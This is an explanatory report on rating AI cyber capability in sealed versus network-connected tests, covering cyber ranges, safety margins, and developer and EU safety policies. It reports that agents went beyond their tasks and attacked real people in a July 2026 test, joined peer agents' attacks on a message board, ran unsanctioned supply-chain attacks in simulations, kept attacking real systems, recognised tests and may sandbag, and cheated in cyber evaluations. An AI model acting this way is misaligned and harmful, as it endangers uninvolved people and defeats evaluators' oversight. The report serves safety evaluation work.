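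The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that they had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

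The incident is still good evidence against relying only on single-agent ratings. Such a rating measures what one agent can do with a fixed budget and the information it can find alone, but these agents pooled their budgets and information. It also wouldn't measure how agents respond to requests from other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

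Measuring how much of this was due to the connection would require giving the same total budget to one agent, to many agents that cannot communicate, and to many that can. Kim and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, but with no more than four agents in a group. Until there are results for hundreds of agents, a rating based on a single agent should at least state how many copies will be able to communicate once deployed, and their total budget.

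## Estimating connected capability from a sealed test

The most direct way to find out what a system can do on a network is to connect it and observe it. AISI did this in the July 2026 cyber test in which some agents acted against real people and organisations. It gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too. At the time, evaluators commonly allowed open access and disabled filters.

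Agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Agents using Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and those using GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Agents using the other five models always stayed within their task. Evaluators have the most reason to measure the newest and strongest models on a live connection, but those may also be the riskiest to connect.

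AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

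AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs them. After these changes, AISI could resume most of its work, but agents in its cyber tests no longer had live internet access. By 9 October, Anthropic had stopped live access in its internal evaluations, and by 23 October, OpenAI had moved to cached and simulated web pages for training.

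AISI does not appear to have restored the access since. It had announced no such change on its blog by 25 November, and it ran its next big cyber test that month with the internet off.

A live test endangers people who never agreed to take part. A sealed test avoids this, but the evaluator has to estimate what the system would have done with a network connection.

### What a sealed result supports

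*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on a system's capability. A system that finds a certain kind of security flaw in a test can do at least that much, and the evaluator can predict roughly how it would do on more tasks from the same set. It is much less clear how far the ability carries over to another context, such as a live network.

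Suppose a job has three steps that a system can do on its own machine, and it succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all three is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

A sealed test of these steps would give a score of about 73%. But outside the test, the job may also include two steps that need the network, such as opening an account with an online service and persuading a stranger to reply. If the system manages each of these 10% of the time, its chance of finishing the whole job is 0.73 × 0.1 × 0.1, or less than 1%, so the sealed score is far too high.

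Now suppose that the job has only the three local steps, and that the network lets the system download a tool that raises its success rate on each of them to 98%:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94

In this case, the sealed score is too low. A sealed score can therefore be higher or lower than what the system would achieve with a connection.

Often a connection does both things at once. Let *p* be the success rate on each of *n* local steps in the sealed test, *p*′ the rate on the same steps with a connection, and *q* the rate on each of *m* extra steps that need the network. Then:

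Sealed score = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

Connected score = (*p*′)<sup>*n*</sup> × *q*<sup>*m*</sup>

With both the tool and the two extra steps, the connected score equals the sealed score only if *q* is about 88%. An evaluator who has measured only *p* has no particular reason to expect *q* to have that value.

Even the 73% figure assumes that failures at the three steps are independent. The system would complete the job 90% of the time if it always failed all three steps on the same occasions, and 70% of the time if its failures never coincided.

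A success in a sealed test still sets a lower bound, but only for the task the system completed. A system that can do the three local steps without a connection could also do them with one, as long as it doesn't use the connection badly. But it might fail at a longer job that includes those steps.

A failure is even weaker evidence of connected capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the result revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. In a sealed test, a system may get stuck because it can't get one web page or one piece of software, and it will score the same as if it had no idea what to do.

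*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the general practice behind such tests. Evaluators work out how a system might cause harm, then design proxy tasks to estimate whether it could. The paper recommends that they state the assumptions connecting the proxy to the harm. For a sealed test, these assumptions should cover the steps evaluators left out and the tools they withheld, since each could change the estimate a great deal.

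### Simulated networks

An evaluator can restore some of the missing steps by building a fake network, or cyber range, for the system to act on. AISI at first relied on public capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented a real defender's monitoring. AISI therefore began building its own ranges, with several operating systems and realistic network layouts.

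The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports later results of 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so chance could explain all the differences on The Last Ones.

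AISI also has 95 narrow cyber tasks that each test a single skill. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. At that point, only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, which requires a long chain of steps. No model that passed only about half of the expert-level tasks had finished it.

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped. But AISI noted that its test ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, have no active defenders or defensive tools, and don't penalize setting off an alert. A real attacker would have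 to get in first, then deal with defences and the consequences of setting off alerts.

AISI built Zero Energy as a harder test, spending five months on it with SpecterOps, an American security company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, and AISI expected no public model to succeed in 2026.

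The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
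| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short one more run with GPT-6 Astra. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. Even so, a failed attempt at these prices would deter few attackers.

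Several conditions made the range easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had meant them to begin further out.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI system responding to alerts. It therefore did not test whether the models could avoid detection.
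- Some of Windows's built-in protections, including Credential Guard, were off because they did not work well on simulated machines.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow, because the models only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

The lack of internet access and human guidance probably also held the models back. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

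The network itself could have biased the result in either direction. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten equipment that builds up in a working company. A real network might be harder for the models because it is larger and less familiar, or easier because it has careless employees and outdated servers.

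AISI presents its results as a minimum, which is right for this particular network. For a real company, the test's lack of defenders might matter more than its lack of internet access. Irregular, a private firm that tests AI systems for cyber risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% success both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If avoiding a security team were one extra step with a 52% chance of success, near-certain overall success would fall to roughly even odds. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's evasion challenges may be easier or harder than avoiding a real team for 15 hours.

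Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, and AISI describes that target as hardened. Both findings may be right, since the targets were different and Zero Energy's configuration error and disabled protections may have made it less hardened than AISI intended. AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the next version and to test models from starting positions outside and inside the network. Evaluators could then measure separately how often a model gets in and what it can do once inside.

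The NCSC's interpretation seems about right. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

### Stored pages and sorted failures

Simulated networks mainly restore the steps that involve acting on other machines, while stored web pages restore access to information. A system with a good copy of the web can look up a method or read a manual, which may raise its success rate on the local steps, but it cannot open an account or get help from a stranger. Pages generated by a program can fill some of the gaps in the copy, but they may contain mistakes that the real pages wouldn't.

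An evaluator could estimate the remaining gap using an older model that is safer to connect. If the older model scored 50% with stored pages and 60% on the live web, the evaluator might add 10 points to a newer model's score with stored pages. But models gain different amounts from the same access. In Kale's experiments, small models gained more than twice as much from search as large ones. A newer model might gain less because it already knows more, or more because it finds uses for the live web that the older one never tried.

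Reading the failed runs can give better evidence than the score alone. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines had evaluators sort failures by whether they would be easy to fix. If a system plans an attack correctly but writes one command in the wrong format, a slightly better scaffold or a little more training would probably fix the problem, whereas an inability to form a workable plan would not be easy to fix.

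Sorting the failures in a sealed test by whether a connection would have fixed them can help estimate a system's connected capability. Suppose a system succeeds in 40 runs out of 100, stops in another 25 because it lacks a common piece of software, and fails in the remaining 35 for reasons a connection would not fix. Its connected score might be between 40% and 65%. It would reach 65% only if all 25 stopped runs succeeded, and some would probably fail at a later step. The range also doesn't account for any steps in the real job that the test left out.

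This sorting was easier in 2024, when agents' records were shorter and their mistakes cruder. The median run on Zero Energy used more than 73 million tokens, far more than a person could read. In 2026, AISI released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. Evaluators who leave the sorting to another AI model have to check that model's judgment too.

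Evaluators now also need to check which successes would carry over to a real network. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A success that exploited a mistake in a cyber range will carry over to real networks that contain the same mistake, but may not carry over to others.

### Safety margins

When an evaluator can't measure the gap, a developer can allow for it by acting before the sealed score reaches the threshold. If *s* is the sealed score, *T* the threshold and *m* the safety margin, the developer treats the system as having crossed the threshold when:

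*s* + *m* ≥ *T*

Whether a developer has to do this depends partly on its own policy and the law. Choosing the margin *m* is harder. Better scaffolds added 8 points in METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents, while Starace found gaps of up to 28 points. Neither result supports using one margin for every test, because the same improvement has very different effects on short and long tasks. The table shows how the imaginary tool from earlier, which raises each step's success rate from 90% to 98%, affects tasks of different lengths.

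| Number of steps | Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 21 |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 47 |
| 32 | 3% | 52% | 49 |

The last row has as many steps as The Last Ones. A system that scored 3% on the sealed test would look harmless, and adding a 20-point margin would still leave it far below a 50% threshold. With one good tool, however, it would cross that threshold. On a long task, the evaluator would do better to record how far each run got and apply the margin to the success rate for each step.

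The results from Zero Energy show the risk of relying on completed runs alone. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished the range, while GPT-6 Astra finished it every time. Nobody could have told from that zero alone whether the next score would be 5% or 100%. The change came from a new model rather than a new connection, but setting a safety margin for a new connection is difficult for the same reason.

The test's compute limit also affects the margin. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the limit, the margin has to cover what the model would gain from more computing power as well as anything the network would add.

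Adding a margin to the sealed test score works best when the test contains every step of the job and the network would only make those steps easier. A margin cannot make up for a missing step, such as opening an account or winning someone's trust, because the test never measured whether the system could do it.

### Adding access in stages

Evaluators can also restore access in stages. A system might start with no network access, then get a stored library of software, then a short list of approved websites that it can read but not write to, and finally a live connection with monitoring that can block an action before it reaches anyone. Running the same tasks at each stage shows how much each kind of access adds, whereas granting all access at once shows only the total effect.

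This is close to the policy AISI adopted after July. It already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and staff must now justify internet access in cyber tests instead of allowing it by default. The extra runs would be affordable, since twelve runs at each of four stages would cost about $8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy.

It is difficult to decide when to move up a stage. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of runs. At that rate, about 10% of ten-run sets would contain no violations. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35, about 75% would contain none. Ten well-behaved runs on a restricted connection are therefore weak grounds for opening it further, and the system may also behave differently when it has access to more.

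A simulation of the outside world can provide some warning before real people are involved. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Rates like these would give an evaluator good reason to keep Astra off the live internet in a cyber test, before anything had been sent to a real programmer.

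The live stage will probably always carry some risk. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success in several of the July cases was narrow and depended on somebody being alert. Evaluators could reduce the risk by using real services whose owners have agreed to take part, as Kinniment and colleagues did when they sought a consenting student for their phishing test. But people who have agreed to a test may be more suspicious than usual, so a system might persuade fewer of them than it would strangers.

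### When a system recognises the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in the test much as it would in use. It may not if it can tell the two apart, and sealing the environment does not remove the clues. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This one experiment shows that an agent can find out such details, but not how often agents do so in ordinary tests.

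A system that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the system recognises the test, *p* its success rate when it doesn't, and *p<sub>r</sub>* its rate when it does. The evaluator sees:

Observed score = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rp<sub>r</sub>*

If a system recognises the test in 40% of runs and deliberately fails all of them, an observed score of 30% means its real success rate is 50%. To make this correction, the evaluator must know how often the system recognises the test and what it does when it does so. The system's written reasoning may help, but a system can recognise a test without writing that down.

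A system can also mistake the real world for a test. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, so the model had reason to assume the real organisations it found were part of the exercise.

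The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than the company would have liked.

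Three incidents are too few to establish that newer models handle this better. They also cannot be used to estimate *r*, because Anthropic was looking for runs that had reached real systems, not counting how often its models suspected a test. The evidence was mixed on whether the agent in AISI's own incident believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Mythos 5's case suggests that a model can be more willing to attack when it believes it is in a simulation. If so, a sealed cyber test may overstate how often a system would attack real targets, even while it correctly measures whether the system could. Making the simulation more realistic would reduce this problem, but a model that has spent much of its training on convincing copies of the web might more easily believe that the real web is a copy too.

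This problem affects failures much more than successes. Whether or not GPT-6 Astra realised that Zero Energy was a test, it could not have solved the range without the necessary skills. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have been holding back when it failed. Nothing in the published results suggests that it was, and it probably failed because it lacked the ability, but a developer that wanted to rely on such a failure would need some evidence that the model had tried.

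## What safety policies and laws tell evaluators to assume

A developer's safety policy, or the law, may settle some of the choices that an evaluator would otherwise have to make. The most important are which tools and connections the tested system must have, whether its safeguards are on or off, whether the rating must allow for better tools and scaffolds that appear later, and whether a new connection after release requires a new evaluation.

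### The texts and their force

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet those duties. Developers may follow the Code or show that they comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

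The three largest Western developers also have their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising it, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

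In the United States, CAISI's guidance on evaluation cheating covers tool access, but it is only advice. The table briefly answers each question.

| Text | Tools and connections in the test | Safeguards in the test | Allowance for later improvements | New evaluation after a new connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tools count towards "systemic risk" status | Left to the Code | Left to the Code | Left to the Code |
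| EU Code of Practice | Those of likely misusers and of expected use | Evaluators should have a version with few safeguards | A safety margin | Yes, if the change is material |
| OpenAI's framework | Best scaffolds now available | Off, or nearly so | Result treated as a lower bound | Yes, if the old report no longer applies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Scaffolds like those people will probably build | Danger levels assume no mitigations | Alerts set to go off early | Yes, if a new version is materially more capable |
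| Anthropic's policy | No rule | No rule | No set margin | No specific rule |
| CAISI's guidance on cheating | Whatever the realistic setting would offer | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Which tools the system must have

A model's access to tools can affect whether it falls under the strictest rules of the European Union's AI Act. Models usually qualify by size, since a developer must presume systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, and *Recital 111* includes "the tools it has access to" among them. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

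This criterion is hard to apply because a model on its own has no tools. A developer may sell the same weights as a bare model and as an assistant with a browser, and a customer may connect the bare model to a bank account. The phrase could refer to the tools the developer supplies or to any tools that anyone has connected. Either way, the criterion is closest to contextual capability.

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The recorded capabilities depend on the test conditions, as GLM 5.3 Flash's two exam scores show. If evaluators tested the leading models with web search and a smaller model without it, the smaller model could fall short of the standard only because it had no search tool.

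The Code is much more specific about testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix on elicitation as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods. These can include prompting, further training, and changes to the scaffold, tools, rate limits and computing power available during the test. The result must match both what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model.

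These two standards can require very different tests. A hospital's scheduling assistant may need only a calendar, so a test of its expected use could leave out web access. A criminal who got hold of the same model would probably give it a terminal, a browser and some attack software. If the assessment covered misuse, a developer that expected only hospital customers would still have to consider the criminal's set-up.

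Rating absolute capability requires a list of admissible affordances, and the misuse standard provides a practical one, limited to what a realistic attacker would have. An evaluator would not assume that a lone amateur has a team of willing chemists, but might assume that a state does. Evaluators must still use a good deal of judgment, because two of them may have different attackers in mind.

Under a similar rule in OpenAI's framework, evaluators should use the model's most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its tests should include further training, since outsiders will be able to do that too. OpenAI also defines its highest level of cyber risk, Critical, partly by what a "tool-augmented" model could do, so testing the model without tools would not be enough to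 rule out that level.

Google DeepMind aims to test a model with the scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to use when they build systems with the model. This requires predicting ordinary use as much as attacks. CAISI's advice on cheating also starts from what would be available in realistic use.

Anthropic's current policy contains no general rule about tools or web access. The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But one threshold does depend on a system's connections. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting independently and deceptively. Such a system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

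The same weights could be over this threshold in one place and under it in another, so an evaluator has to know where a system will work and what it will have access to. Inside an AI company, a model might help train its successor and write the successor's safety tests, which it could not do in a customer's chat window. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments.

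None of the rules on elicitation specifically requires a live internet connection. This has mattered more since the incidents of July 2026. A realistic attacker has the live web, so a developer that tests with stored pages needs some reason to think they are a good enough substitute. The Code's standard of matching a misuser's capabilities does not specify how close the substitute must be.

### With safeguards or without

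OpenAI's framework separates two questions that are often confused: what a model could do for someone who got past its filters and refusals, and how much risk remains while those safeguards are working. Capability tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if OpenAI has to make one for the purpose. The company then assesses the safeguards in a second report.

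The Code takes the same approach, because misusers may be able to remove a model's safeguards. It also provides for giving evaluators, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safety measures as possible. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as those at which, without mitigations, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, explicitly required evaluators to assume that users might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. Evaluators therefore had to test models without the safety mechanisms that could hide a dangerous ability, and consider what an attacker could add with scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. Anthropic dropped these instructions when it rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026.

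Anthropic has replaced them with a duty to argue its case in published Risk Reports, which must describe the evaluations it ran, its safeguards and the remaining risk. For chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument covering both use of its products and theft of the model's weights. A thief could remove the filters, so testing with safeguards off is still the natural way to support that argument, but the policy doesn't require it.

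The recommended argument for automated research must also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access. They may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, which a test of the public version alone would miss.

### Allowing for better tools later

A rating made today may be too low next year if somebody builds a better scaffold. The Code's safety margins should therefore allow for improvements after the assessment as well as weak elicitation during it, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margins should be. METR (2025) published a sample framework based on the Code that includes such margins and sets trigger points for light and full evaluations throughout development and deployment.

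In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use, because elicitation keeps improving. Its evaluators are supposed to account for that uncertainty and reconsider their tests when methods change. Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold for its early-warning tests so that the alert should come before a model reaches the dangerous level between rounds of testing.

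Anthropic's policy history shows why developers might avoid precise margins. The first version of its policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective training compute to reach a dangerous level. The second version, in October 2024, replaced this buffer with informal estimates of how further research would improve performance. Anthropic said that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the size of the buffer confidently.

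The sixfold buffer, meant for larger models, would also have been too small to cover the gains from some tools. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one scaffold improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A gain that large would take a model from a factor of six below the threshold to a factor of about 1.7 above it.

Anthropic did not fully meet even the precise rules. In its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests under the first version finished three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could at least compare the lapses with a written rule, which would be much harder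 under version 3.4.

### Giving a released model a browser

Suppose a developer releases a chat assistant without web access in January. In March the developer adds a browser that can fill in forms and log in to accounts, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Under the Code, the first step is to review the January evaluation. Expected use includes integrations the developer was already planning, so if the browser was among them, the January tests should have included something equivalent, and the March launch may need little further work.

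If the plan did not include the browser, the developer has to decide whether it materially changes what the model can do or undermines the earlier argument that the risks were acceptable. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of such a change, and a browser that can log in to accounts would probably count. The developer would then have to update its Model Report, the document it gives the EU's AI Office describing the model's risks. Because the change was deliberate, the developer would have to finish the new assessment before offering the browser to customers.

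OpenAI has written these duties into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a Model Report if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether an update is needed.

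The word "materially" gives the developer some room, because the developer is the first to judge what counts as material. The rule is also weaker when somebody else adds the browser, because a company that buys access to the bare model can connect it to the web in an afternoon, and the developer may not hear about it for months. The Code expects developers to consider integrations they know of for similar models, which helps with common tools like browsers but not with unusual ones.

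Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Adding a browser to an old model does not clearly count, since the model itself hasn't changed. A large enough gain in capability might count if "model" meant the whole system, but the policy does not specify whether it does.

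A second provision could apply if the January Risk Report had described the lack of web access as a safeguard. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with such descriptions or to report important changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. So it would have to consider the browser's effect on risk, but not necessarily rerun the old tests.

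The next regular Risk Report would cover the model in any case. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and each describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the model gained access to the browser the day after that date, the following report might not appear for about seven months. That report would have to document capability evaluations for the model, but no clause requires them to be new or to include the browser.

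Despite this difference between the two texts, Anthropic could not ignore the browser in Europe, because it has signed the Code. It deals with legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and a developer subject to both texts has to meet the stricter one. OpenAI's framework is closer to the Code on this point, because it requires a new review when a significant new feature makes the existing capability or safeguard report no longer reasonably applicable.

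Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy deals well with changes the developer has no part in, such as a website opening its service to AI agents. The Code's six-monthly review might catch such a change for the most capable models, and so might a Risk Report, but no product launch would prompt either one.

### What developers report doing

Developers often do more than their frameworks require, and sometimes do something different. The Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their 2025 models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These included flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts at each task in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Such reports help readers interpret a score, but a developer can leave out conditions it doesn't want to discuss.

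OpenAI followed its framework's rule on safeguards for measuring capability in the cyber evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident, where containment failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that these evaluations ran with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

OpenAI also acted on an uncertain result in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Acting then was a much stronger policy than waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, not only at release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some training while the company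 strengthened its research environments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, addresses access more directly than the company's 2025 framework does. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. At each stage, reviewers consider whether protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". A model could therefore need stronger protections because it was about to gain more access, even if its weights had not changed.

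OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that the company's offline research settings differ from the settings where customers use its models. The company therefore needs separate evidence about the tools customers will have, which the reviews at later stages could supply. A browser added after release would presumably deserve another review, but the post only describes stages of deployment and does not set a rule for every new connection.

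Anthropic's practice also goes beyond the wording of its policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about harm from internal and external use, and has sections on sandboxes, monitoring and classifiers that can block an action. The report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that they may recognise tests more often. It assesses particular deployments rather than giving a single capability score, although the policy leaves Anthropic free to choose different evidence next time.

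OpenAI wants to turn some of its recent practices into firmer rules. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A full safety case would set out the evidence and argument that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

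## The arguments for each basis of rating

Safety policies and laws set some test conditions, but they rarely explain why a developer should act on one rating rather than another. The four main bases for a rating are what the system could do once connected to a network, what the model does alone, what the system does as deployed, and how much it adds to what people can already do.

### Rating by what a system could reach

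The argument for rating a system by its connected potential is mostly about timing:

1. Safeguards must be ready before serious harm is possible.
2. Users, thieves or the system itself can add connections after the rating.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
4. A developer should therefore rate a system by what it could reach.

Apollo Research comes closest to the view that a system should be rated by its reach, meaning what it could do once connected to a network. It wants auditors to find risks before damage occurs, but under its framework, the amount of auditing grows with a system's current affordances as well as its absolute capabilities. A strong system with few connections would therefore need less scrutiny than the same system with many. A rating by reach would treat the two alike if the first could obtain the second's connections.

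Requiring safeguards in advance is reasonable for harms that are severe and hard to undo. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers and governments either to show that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to put much stronger guardrails in place before wide release. One objection is that filters also turn away legitimate researchers. For a model that writes slightly better spam, that would probably be reason enough to wait and respond to actual abuse. The objection is much weaker against capability thresholds because they concern much larger harms.

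A system is also likely to gain connections after it is rated. Customers can add their own, and Apollo Research points out that expensive, highly capable systems attract thieves and may become able to copy their own weights out of the developer's control. Stix and colleagues expect growing commercial and strategic pressure to give systems wider access, even without theft or escape. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have, or could get by themselves, enough access and ability to end up beyond human control if they malfunction.

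A developer that runs the model on its own servers may reply that it can watch for dangerous connections and respond when they appear. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm happens first. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous connection appears, *L* the total harm if nobody responds, and *d* the share of that harm that happens before the developer can respond. If extra safeguards would cost *c* and prevent all of the harm, they are worth having from the start when:

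*pdL* > *c*

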